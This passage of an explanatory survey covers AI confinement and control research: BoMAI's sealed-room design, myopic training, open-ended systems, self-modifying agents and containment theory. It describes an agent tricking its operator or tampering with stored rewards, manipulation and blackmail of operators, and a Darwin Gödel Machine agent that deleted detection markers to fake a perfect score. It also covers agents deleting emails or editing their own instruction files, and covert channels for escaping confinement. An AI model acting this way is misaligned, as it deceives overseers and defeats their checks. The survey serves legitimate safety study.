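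The proof depends on BoMAI learning to predict the results of both its own plans and the mentor's actions. Its predictions about its own plans become accurate because it keeps carrying them out. Its predictions about the mentor's actions become accurate because it keeps handing over control as long as it expects to learn from the mentor. Once both kinds of prediction are accurate, the plan with the highest predicted reward must be at least about as good as the mentor's.

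Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than people, because no one learns everything they could from what they observe. This is speculation, and the theorem guarantees only the mentor's level of performance. Once satisfied with how BoMAI performs, the operators could dismiss the mentor, but they would no longer have any guarantee that it would keep improving.

### Where the simple argument fails

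The four-step argument describes what BoMAI would gain in reality. But BoMAI acts on its model of reality, which it has to learn, and its experience may not distinguish between two models of where rewards come from:

- The reward is the number the operator types.
- The reward is the number the computer stores.

Both models make the same predictions as long as nobody alters the computer's memory, but they can lead to different plans. Suppose the best honest plan earns 0.7 per step. Under the second model, BoMAI might do better by tricking the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that changes the stored numbers to 1. The episode would be over by then, but the altered numbers would still count as that episode's rewards under the second model. BoMAI would choose the trick even if the only reward that matters is the one the operator typed.

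Cohen and colleagues found this flaw themselves. They conclude that even when a causal diagram shows that an agent has nothing to gain from an action, the agent may still take it. The same caution applies to the diagrams other researchers have used to analyse the counterfactual oracle.

### Making harmful beliefs improbable

Evidence cannot distinguish the two models, so Cohen and colleagues use prior weights to separate them. They give each world-model two working memories. One has a fixed number of cells, *ℓ*, each holding a 0 or a 1. The other is unlimited, but the model can use it only between episodes.

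A model in which the operator's typing determines the reward can avoid simulating the outside world while the door is shut. It computes outside events between episodes, when its memory is unlimited. A model in which later tampering determines the reward must compute what the operator will do outside before it can output the episode's reward. That calculation has to fit in the limited memory available during the episode, so this model should need more memory cells.

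The prior weight is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, a model that needs ten extra cells has its weight multiplied by 0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.001, if the two models are otherwise equal. If they also make the same predictions, Bayes' rule always multiplies both weights by the same amount. The harmful model then stays about 1,000 times less probable however long BoMAI runs.

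A penalty of this size is not enough if the harmful model predicts slightly better. Ten observations to which it gave twice as much probability would cancel the penalty. There are also infinitely many models with large memories. Consider a single program with every possible memory limit. Compared with the version that has *ℓ* cells, all the larger versions together have a weight of

β + β² + β³ + … = β / (1 − β)

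When β is 0.5, this equals 1, so the larger versions together have the same total weight as the original. When β is 0.001, their total weight is only about a thousandth of the original's. The designers also have to allow for all the other programs.

The proof therefore treats all the models that need more memory than the true one as a single combined model. An earlier theorem of Hutter's shows that the probability that this combined model's predictions will look at least *c* times better than the true model's infinitely often is at most 1/*c*. If the true model starts with over 1,000 times the combined model's weight, there is less than one chance in 1,000 that BoMAI will keep returning to models that use too much memory. Designers can make this probability as small as they like by reducing β.

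A small β also slows learning, because an accurate model of the room needs memory too. With β at 0.001, BoMAI needs about ten bits of evidence to justify each extra cell, so it would need about 10 million bits before it preferred an accurate model with a million more cells than a crude one. A participant in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* raised a similar problem about an earlier version, which penalised computing time instead of memory. The participant doubted that anyone could find a β that was both safe and useful, because trial and error would itself be unsafe. Cohen suggested starting with a very small β and increasing it, since too small a value makes BoMAI useless but not dangerous. Designers who do this still need a way to tell when to stop.

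### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if its reward corresponds to something in the real world that doesn't depend on the outside effects of the current episode's actions. The safety theorem is

P(from some episode onward, BoMAI's chosen model is always benign) → 1 as β → 0

Its proof combines three statements. The chosen model is accurate from some episode onward. It also eventually uses no more memory than the true model, with a probability that approaches 1 as β shrinks. By assumption, every accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. With the same probability, the chosen model is therefore eventually benign.

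The theorems assume that a true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers. If BoMAI considers every possible program, this only requires the world to behave like some program with access to random numbers, which is a weak assumption. But the computer would need enormous processing power to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. A practical version would use a smaller set of models that almost certainly left out the true one, so the theorems would no longer apply.

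**Harmful models need more memory.** This assumption is specific to BoMAI, and the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues examined neural networks submitted to a public leaderboard for ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest network that performed better than the median and counted the units in its widest layer. Tasks described by two to four numbers needed 8 to 24 units, while two tasks described by 24 numbers needed 400 and 1,600. Larger environments generally went with larger networks, but the fourfold difference between tasks of the same size suggests that difficulty matters too. The researchers do not claim to have settled the question. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

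The assumption also compares a perfectly accurate model with harmful ones that are only nearly accurate. A harmful model might save memory by simplifying the room and use it to represent the world outside. The definition of "nearly accurate" limits the total error in all future predictions, which makes this harder, but nobody has proved it impossible.

The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the computer. Cohen and colleagues note that every result in computer science assumes this, but it matters more than usual here because a single act of tampering could lead BoMAI to favor the wrong model of its rewards. If somebody changed the stored rewards to 1, BoMAI's records would fit the model in which rewards are whatever the computer stores, and would count against the benign model.

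**The room leaks nothing.** In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the shells. A metal cage blocks radio signals. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, killing the operator. The researchers consider the operator's job less risky than a coal miner's or an astronaut's. Vibrations through the solid support under the glass box are the hardest leak to stop, and the researchers only sketch a solution. If a message got out during an episode, someone outside might act on it while BoMAI could still earn rewards, and the second step of the argument would fail.

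### What may happen before the limit

The word "asymptotically" in the paper's title means the guarantee holds only in the long run. The theorem gives no number of episodes after which BoMAI is safe, and it is consistent with any finite number of harmful episodes before BoMAI becomes safe.

To illustrate the problem, *How BoMAI Might fail* describes a hypothetical angel who blocks each of BoMAI's plans to take over the world at the moment the episode ends. BoMAI eventually learns that such plans don't increase its reward and stops trying them, so the angel has only a finite number of plans to block. Without the angel, the first plan might succeed.

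Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI should learn things in a safe order. The mentor can quickly teach it that it earns nothing more in an episode once the door opens. Learning enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans should take much longer, because BoMAI never observes that world directly. They admit that this argument is informal. It is plausible as an answer to crude plans, but less so as an answer to the belief about stored rewards, because everything the mentor can demonstrate is consistent with that belief as long as nobody tampers with the memory.

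The computer engineer Wei Dai won the largest prize in Cohen's discussion for a comment warning that the most probable world-model might contain intelligent beings. A program that describes a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves could be shorter than one that predicts a human operator directly. The simulated beings might work out that somebody was using their predictions, predict accurately until BoMAI trusted their model, and then mislead it. Cohen thought such a program would be slower than one that made the same predictions directly. But when Christiano pressed a related point, Cohen put the chance that such models would dominate the early version at about one in five, which he agreed was very high. The later penalty on memory should also count against simulating a civilisation during an episode, but the proof still covers only the limit.

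Nobody can run BoMAI, because besides simulating the world, it would have to compare every possible sequence of texts. With only two possible texts at each of 20 steps, there are about a million sequences, and real texts offer far more choices. Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, an exhaustive search through the moves of a game that came before practical programs such as AlphaZero. The comparison is a fair defence of theoretical work, but a practical version of BoMAI would need its own safety analysis, since each shortcut could break the proof.

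### Convincing answers and dangerous ideas

The operator rewards answers that seem good, so BoMAI learns to be convincing, and it needs to be correct only when the operator can recognize a wrong answer. Christiano thought this was the main obstacle to using BoMAI in competition with less restricted systems. Dai gave the example of an operator who described some symptoms and asked whether they needed emergency treatment. BoMAI would answer "no" even if the true answer was "yes", because rushing to hospital would end the episode and its rewards. The operator could reduce this incentive by giving a single reward for the whole episode, which could come at any time.

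Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive its operators, but they argue that people can recover from this. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, the operators can return better informed and ask for the best argument against the next one. This could help with a single proposal, but Dai objected that every argument can have a counterargument, so the operators would have to search an enormous tree of arguments by hand.

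BoMAI might also find it easier to manipulate the operator than to do the task. Dai put the chance above 90% that, in a long enough conversation, hypnosis or something like it would be the best way to earn rewards. *How BoMAI Might fail* describes a case in which BoMAI finds a persuasive argument that people should do whatever AIs want. The operator would reward it generously, and might then leave the room and spread the idea. The harm could be just as great even though BoMAI would gain nothing from the idea's spread.

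Cohen replied that an idea BoMAI chose for its effect on one person in a room would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe outside by accident. A second person could also watch the operator for signs of manipulation and end the episode. Dai answered that repeated attempts to fix the problem would give BoMAI more chances to find a really dangerous idea. Cohen's reply does show that such an accident is a smaller danger than an agent that deliberately seeks power. But the safety theorem covers only what BoMAI has reason to do, so it does not rule out accidental harm from BoMAI's answers.

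Cohen and colleagues also consider blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gave it high rewards. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by taking no action there as a result of the episode.

### The 2021 version

Two years later, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, closed a gap in how the prior measured memory. A program can store information in its internal states as well as in its memory cells, so the new measure is

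memory = ℓ + log₂ S

where *S* is the number of states. Doubling the number of states counts as one extra cell, so a program with 1,024 states counts as having ten more cells than a program with one. The new version also proves that the prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, which the performance theorem requires. The leaderboard evidence is the same as before.

The paper also proposes two variants meant to produce answers that are correct, not just convincing. In the first, two agents in the sealed room argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. One earns a reward if the operator decides on "yes" and the other if the operator decides on "no", and both lose if the door opens early. Each agent therefore has a reason to expose the other's false arguments, and neither gains from having power outside the room.

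The second variant is meant to "enlighten" the operator. After the conversation, the operator estimates the probability of a future event, such as a drug shrinking tumours in a trial. BoMAI tries to maximise the logarithm of the probability that the operator gave to the actual outcome. If the drug works, an estimate of 90% scores −0.11 and an estimate of 50% scores −0.69. If it fails, the 90% estimate scores −2.30. BoMAI therefore does best by telling the operator things that lead to accurate predictions. It has no reason to rig the trial, because it predicts the results as a sequence that its actions cannot influence.

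This variant still needs the room. Cohen and colleagues point out that without it, the agent could gain by taking power and replacing the operator with a better predictor. The agent may also ignore the user's question. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen imagined asking a similar system how to cure cancer and getting a lesson in economics instead, because the operator knew less about economics.

### Myopia in trained models

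BoMAI is myopic by definition, because its planning rule adds up only the rewards of the current episode. Developers can't write such a rule into a neural network. They can train the network in short episodes, but it may learn a goal that earns the same rewards in training and extends beyond the episode once the network is in use. In the comments below *How BoMAI Might fail*, one participant argues that a trained agent repeats ways of thinking that earned rewards in training and doesn't pursue reward itself. The other replies that maximising the electrical current in a particular wire of the reward circuit would also have earned those rewards. BoMAI's two models of reward raise the same difficulty, but a neural network has no explicit prior that designers could use to penalise the harmful alternative.

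*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tests a practical form of myopic training. Each step is rewarded for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, regardless of what actually happens later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training rewarded it for passing its own tests, so it learned to write tests that were too easy. With myopic training it did not learn to do this, because easy tests earned no credit from the program's later success.

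The method relies on the overseer to recognise a good early step, so the model may never learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. It also doesn't prevent the model from cheating within a single step. Unlike BoMAI, it needs no sealed room and works on existing models, but there is no proof that the trained model values only the short term.

Cohen has since argued for legal limits on agents that are not myopic. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines a long-term planning agent as one that prefers the plans it expects to serve its goal best over a long period. The paper argues that tests cannot show that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind is safe. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous, and if the test gives it no such chance, the agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave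 well until the test is over. The paper recommends that governments prohibit developers from building such agents and control the resources needed to build them. A learner like BoMAI would fall outside this definition as long as its episodes stayed short, but a highly capable research assistant that pursued one goal for months would meet it.

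## Whether the restrictions hold for an open-ended system

BoMAI works in short episodes, but many researchers want AI that keeps making discoveries indefinitely, as science does. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define this property and argue that any superhuman AI would need it.

### Novel and learnable

A system produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or game strategies, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after studying only the first *t*, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

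- Novelty: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every *T* and any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Observers get better at predicting any particular artifact as they keep learning, but if they stop, they will always have harder artifacts ahead. Suppose the error in predicting artifact number T after studying the first t artifacts is T − t. Someone who stops after 10 artifacts has an error of 10 on the twentieth and 20 on the thirtieth, while someone who has studied 25 has an error of only 5 on the thirtieth.

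A television showing static fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned that the picture is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps jumping between unrelated channels fails the second, because seeing the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

Running for a long time is therefore not enough to make a system open-ended, since static can run forever. Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because the range of tasks and the size of its network were limited.

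Open-endedness also differs from generality. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and taught them something, but it could only play Go. A language model is general but usually learns from a fixed dataset, and an observer could in principle learn everything in it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model might still combine ideas in its context in an open-ended way if something outside the model checked the results. Freezing the weights therefore does not rule out open-endedness.

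Open-endedness doesn't require self-modification either. AlphaGo's strategies changed while its learning algorithm stayed the same. A polymorphic virus does modify itself, but it isn't open-ended, because an observer who has learned how it scrambles its code sees nothing new.

The definition of open-endedness depends heavily on the observer. A series of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from them, or for an alien who already knows all about aircraft.

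### From unpredictable to unsafe

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition and argue that open-ended systems need their own safety research before anyone deploys them. The core of their argument has three steps:

1. An open-ended system keeps producing artifacts that are new to its observers.
2. A safety check reflects what the checker knew at the time.
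3. Later artifacts may therefore fall outside what the check covered.

They conclude that safety must be an ongoing assessment and not a single test before release. In their notation, the risk of an artifact *A*, as judged at time *t*, is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where *h* measures harm and M_t is what the observer has learned so far. A safety certificate fails if one artifact has a risk of at most ε and a later one has a risk above ε.

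Both estimates in this condition use the observer's knowledge at time *t*. A checker who already rates the later artifact as too risky can refuse to certify it or issue an approval that expires. The formula doesn't describe the worse case, in which the checker rates an artifact as safe and it turns out to be harmful.

The three steps are sound, but they show only that a check may stop covering what the system produces. The system is unsafe only if some of the artifacts it can produce are harmful and it produces one of them. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap when they write that the failure of alignment is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it also requires a standard of what people value.

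A system can keep producing novelty without exploring everything within its reach. Hughes and colleagues mention strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat programs modelled on AlphaZero because the programs' training had not prepared them for such play. An open-ended system might never come across a particular dangerous artifact, but it might also miss a serious flaw in itself.

A system can also be unpredictable in one respect and predictable in another. For example, few people can guess a strong chess program's next move, but anyone can predict that it will be legal.

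Sheth and colleagues cite incidents involving OpenClaw agents, which they call precursors of open-ended systems. One agent began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled nightly additions to its own SOUL.md file, the kind of drift that earlier experiments on memory and instructions also found. The causes were a lost instruction and an unprotected file. A system that produced nothing new could fail in the same ways, so these incidents don't show whether the restrictions would hold for an open-ended system.

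Under the second condition, an observer who keeps learning keeps improving, but a checker could still fall further behind the newest artifacts. Suppose the error is T² − t², which satisfies both conditions. Even if the checker has studied every artifact so far, the error on the next one is (t + 1)² − t² = 2t + 1, which is 21 after ten artifacts and 201 after a hundred.

### A machine that writes theorems forever

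A machine could write theorems of arithmetic in a fixed formal language. It starts from a set of axioms and applies fixed rules of inference, and a separate checker prints a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. To be open-ended for mathematicians, the machine has to choose theorems that surprise them and help them understand later ones, which a list like 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on would not do. No procedure can decide for every statement of arithmetic whether the axioms prove it, so the machine need not run out of surprising theorems.

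Nobody can predict the millionth theorem that a theorem-printing machine will produce. But however long the machine runs, it prints only theorems, it cannot send an email or a command to another computer, and its program stays the same. Open-endedness therefore doesn't by itself break restrictions on whether a system can modify itself, what answers it can give or what it can access.

A strict limit on resources rules out endless novelty. A machine with *B* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^B possible states. It must eventually return to an earlier state, and if it is deterministic, it will repeat itself from then on. For any ordinary computer, this would take far too long to matter. Open-ended learning also conflicts with the earlier theorem on capacity, because a learner that keeps enlarging its family of models loses the guarantee of reliable learning.

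A machine that can only print theorems can still contribute to harm if people act on them. Suppose it proves that a certain short procedure factors large numbers quickly. A programmer could use this theorem to write software that breaks widely used codes, even though every restriction on the machine has held.

People would also have little time to notice the danger if software automatically turned each new procedure into a working program. Hughes and colleagues warn that discoveries with both good and bad uses become more dangerous when an open-ended system acts directly on its surroundings.

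Feedback creates another route, because the formal language limits what the machine can print but not how it chooses which theorem to print first. If mathematicians rate the theorems and the machine learns from their ratings, it may start choosing theorems for their effect on readers. Its choices could also carry a message, like the low-bandwidth oracle's choices from a fixed list.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

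The theorem machine is imaginary, but researchers have built self-modifying agents with open-ended search in mind. The best known is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It tests each rewrite on programming tasks, rather than proving that the rewrite will help, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must.

It begins with one coding agent, built around a frozen language model, and repeats four steps:

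1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own tests and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the tests. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

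The archive matters because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. The best agent's ancestry included two such drops in score. Versions of the system that kept only the latest agent, or had the original agent do all the editing, made less progress.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts and pick the best. The weights of the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. The new code also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search. It solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the improved code.

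The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, and each run had a strict time limit. They could edit only their own Python code, not the outer program that kept the archive and picked the parents. The archive recorded where every change came from. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues did find one agent that cheated on its evaluation. The underlying model sometimes invented a test result instead of running the test, and in a separate experiment they asked the system to fix this fault. They scored each agent with a hidden program that detected invented results by looking for certain markers in the agent's records. One agent reduced the fault without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes because it had stopped recording the markers, even though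 its instructions said not to change them. Such cheating was more common when the agents could read the detection program.

The agent stayed inside the sandbox and edited only the code it had permission to edit. The evaluation failed because it depended on records that the agent's own code produced. Under the earlier list-based definition of self-modification, the designers should have listed the recording of markers as protected, along with the detector.

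Zhang and colleagues call the search open-ended, but they didn't measure whether the agents stayed novel and learnable for any observer. Even if they had, eighty rounds on a fixed set of tests could not show endless novelty. The experiment is better evidence of how far self-modification can improve an agent whose model is frozen.

### The successors and their limits

Later systems let the agents change more. *Hyperagents* also lets them edit the procedure that proposes changes, which people wrote for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agents built themselves a tool for tracking performance and a persistent memory of what had worked. These improvements carried over to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, an improvement procedure evolved on other tasks raised accuracy from 0 to 62%, while the original procedure typically produced no improvement.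 The starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed only because its answers were in the wrong format.

The agents could not change the evaluator, the task data, the model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the choice of parents. They ran without general network access and never saw the final test tasks. *Hyperagents* says that these results do not establish unbounded improvement.

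*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) lets the evaluators evolve as well. The system divides the search into periods, and one fixed evaluator grades the agents throughout each period. Meanwhile, the system tests rival evaluators on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as human grades. If the best rival does better than the current evaluator, it replaces it at the end of the period, and the system deletes all the scores that depended on the old evaluator.

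| System | What the agents could change | What stayed fixed | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their tools and way of working | Model, tests, rules of the archive | 50% on SWE-bench, from 20% |
| Hyperagents | Also the procedure for proposing changes | Model, evaluator, tasks, number of rounds | 71% agreement with human decisions on research papers, against 63% for a hand-built reviewer |
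| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Also the evaluators | Scoring program, examples with known answers, hidden tests | 82.1% on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, against 75.0% with fixed evaluators |

Evolving the evaluators can correct some faults. A reviewer from a search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate overall.

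An evaluator can still get worse when it changes. If each measured score may differ from the true one by up to η, a new evaluator may be as much as 2η worse than the old one. With an η of two percentage points, five unlucky replacements could lower the true score by 20 points. Comparing the evaluators on every example in the set prevents this loss on that set, but not necessarily on other examples.

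Other work also keeps part of the evaluation out of the system's reach. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates what a self-improving agent can change, including its code and archive, from the resources it relies on, including the model and the test results. It points out that proving a rewrite is an improvement does not prove that the agent can now solve tasks those resources had kept it from solving.

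These experiments show that developers can let an agent change more while keeping a fixed boundary on what it may change. As with AERA, they are weaker evidence that the boundary would hold if the agents had something to gain by crossing it.

### Control and creativity

Each of these searches had a score to raise, which told the researchers what counted as progress. A more open-ended search has no such target. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe three layers at which such a search can drift away from what its designers want:

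- The ideal objective is what the designers hope to get, including safety.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

In biological evolution, the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce. The agent incentives that evolved in humans include hunger, which helped people survive when food was scarce but now contributes to obesity. Evolution produced human intelligence indirectly. The designer of an open-ended search has similarly indirect influence, more like a regulator of an economy than an engineer designing a product.

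Tighter control may remove the benefit. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that would help someone build a weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and what they may tell each other, which could greatly slow progress.

Attempts to control living things have both succeeded and failed. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations. But cane toads, released in Australia to control a pest, did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. The breeders chose which animals would reproduce in every generation, but nobody could do that with the toads after their release. This suggests keeping an open-ended search in a setting where people can still select among its products and stop it. Ecoffet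 and colleagues offer few confident recommendations.

Sheth and colleagues describe the tension as a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They give no proof, and the theorem machine is a counterexample if safety means only staying within a restriction. A faster version would produce more surprising theorems and still print only theorems. The trade-off is more convincing when safety depends on people reviewing each artifact, because reviewers have limited time.

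### Three proposed remedies

One proposal is to let a system explore only behaviour close to what is already known to be safe. A walking robot might try only gaits that differ from an approved one by at most a small amount ε. The robot soon runs out of new gaits if the approved set never grows. But if every successful gait joins the set, a hundred additions could take the robot up to 100ε from the original gaits, so each gait needs a real safety test before it is added.

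The method also needs a measure of distance that tracks danger. This is plausible for a robot, since a slightly longer stride usually has only slightly different effects. It is much less plausible for code, where a tiny edit, such as deleting the one line that limits a motor's speed, can have a large effect. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the related problem of finding good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. Simulation can help if it is realistic enough to reveal the catastrophe.

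Another proposal is a complexity budget, which limits how much each artifact may differ from the last so that people can keep up. Suppose reviewers can read 500 lines of code a day. A budget of 100 lines per change works at five changes a day but not at fifty, so the budget also has to limit the total lines changed per day. Small changes also accumulate, and after 1,000 of them the reviewers may have approved 100,000 lines without understanding how they work together. A short artifact can also be as dangerous as a long one, since a stolen password fits on one line, so people still have to judge each artifact however small it is.

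Fixed rules work best when the system cannot break them. The theorem checker enforces its rule however unfamiliar the theorem is, and a sandbox without a network connection works the same way. Other rules need interpretation, and Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could judge whether an artifact complies with broad written principles. But such a judge may misjudge artifacts unlike any it has learned about, which is the problem in their own argument. A rule that the system itself has to follow is weaker still. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents were told to leave the markers alone, and the agent with the perfect score disobeyed.

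## Whether confinement holds against a highly capable system

Disconnecting a machine from the network works whether or not the system running on it follows instructions. But a barrier is useful only if it covers every way out, including ways its designers haven't thought of, and still holds when the system becomes more capable.

### What a barrier has to cover

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson defined confinement as constraining a running program so that it cannot pass information to any program except its caller. He had in mind a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. For example, a firm might run a rented tax program on its accounts. If the program gets the tax wrong, the firm has the faulty return as evidence, but it will usually notice nothing if the program sends the accounts to the program's owner.

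Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories:

- Storage is anything the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services.
- Covert channels are side effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as how heavily the program loads the computer.

The simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the program to call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, because most programs need services from the operating system. He proposed letting a confined program call others that are either trusted or also confined. The designers of the trusted parts must then list and block every channel, and he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. An easier option is to limit how fast a covert channel can carry data. Even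 a slow leak adds up, as with the oracle's short answers. At one bit per second, a channel can carry about 10,800 characters of text a day.

Another of Lampson's rules, that a confined program must be memoryless, conflicts with learning. The rule exists because the program's owner could otherwise call it later and collect what it had stored. This danger arises only if people on both sides of the boundary use the same copy. A firm that keeps a private copy of the tax program can let it remember last year's accounts. A confined learner therefore needs its own memory, which must stay inside the boundary.

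Lampson trusted the caller, but someone who confines an AI also has to worry about how its output affects the people who read it. His remedy for legitimate channels was to let the caller determine everything the confined program sends through them. A caller can do this for a bill by working out the price in advance, but not for an AI's answers, because a caller who already knew the answers would have no reason to ask.

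A complete barrier for an AI therefore has to cover networks and storage, the side effects of the hardware, and the people who read the AI's output. The sealed room designed for BoMAI, with shielding and a locked-in operator, is meant to cover all of these, and it shows how demanding such a barrier would be. People must also set the barrier up correctly. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access during testing in 2026 without breaking out of confinement. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), people had accidentally given them an internet connection. Similarly, Irregular's coding agent was able to retrain its own model because its permissions allowed it.

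### Layers modelled on a nuclear plant

Engineers who cannot be sure that one barrier is complete put several in a row, an approach called defence in depth. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than 50 ideas for confining an AI and arranges them in four layers, modelled on a nuclear power plant.

| Layer | In a nuclear plant | For an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | A reactor that is safe without active control | Goals and architecture chosen to be safe |
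| Limits and monitoring | Neutron detectors that release rods to stop the reaction | Limits on self-improvement, and automatic shutdown at signs of betrayal |
| Isolation | A concrete shell | No unnecessary contact with the outside world |
| Emergency measures | An exclusion zone of 30 kilometres | Ways to stop an AI that has got out |

Turchin calls preventing unlimited self-improvement the main way to confine an AI. He wants developers to hold it at a level where it is useful but cannot break out, much as operators of a nuclear plant keep the reaction steady rather than try to control an explosion.

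The monitoring layer is meant to catch what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", the moment when an AI that has been cooperating begins to act against its owners. Turchin argues that an AI cannot hide its plans before it has decided to hide them, so that decision may be visible for an instant. Detecting it requires that people or programs can read the AI's thoughts, and he acknowledges that most neural networks don't allow this. Some failures also involve no such turn, as when an AI causes harm by following a badly worded instruction and has no secret plan to detect.

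His argument about secret self-improvement is more persuasive. A confined AI that is not yet superintelligent needs a method simple enough for it to invent and subtle enough for overseers to miss. Building a model of itself, for instance, would more than double its use of computing power, which overseers can measure.

Several layers give strong protection only if they fail independently, and a highly capable AI could cause them all to fail together. Suppose each of the four layers has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all four fail in one case out of 10,000. If there is also a 1% chance that the system is capable enough to defeat all of them, the total risk is slightly above 1%, about 100 times higher.

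Turchin would also ration the AI's use. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 questions safely is 90%. It falls to 37% for 10,000 questions and to less than 0.01% for 100,000. Rationing could work for a few important scientific problems, but not for a commercial assistant. To ask fewer questions, users could have the powerful AI write a narrower program, such as one that searches for drugs, and then use only that program.

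He thinks the layers are relatively likely to contain a human-level AI but may not contain a superintelligent one. Developers should therefore use them to prevent a superintelligence from arising.

### The impossibility argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues go further in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), arguing from mathematics that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in 2021.

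Their proof rests on the halting problem, which is to decide from a program and its input whether the program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

The argument about harm then goes as follows:

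1. Suppose there is a perfect test, Harm(R, D). For any program R and any input D, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T stops, runs a routine that harms people.
4. HaltHarm does harm if T stops, and only if T stops.
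5. Applying the perfect test to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. No program can reveal this in every case, so the perfect test cannot exist.

For example, T could check one number after another for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop if it found one. HaltHarm would then be dangerous only if the conjecture was false. A perfect test for harm would have to settle every conjecture of this kind.

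Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a perfect test for harm. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program with the state of the world as input, so they conclude that a test that works only for some programs would not be enough.

### What the proof leaves open

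The theorem rules out any single test that is right about all programs, but people may still be able to tell whether a particular program is harmful. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), although pessimistic about confinement, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

Alfonseca and colleagues list other questions that no general test can settle, such as whether a program accepts exactly one password. Programmers still write reliable password checkers by choosing designs simple enough to verify. A developer can do the same with a spam filter, which always gives a verdict and stops.

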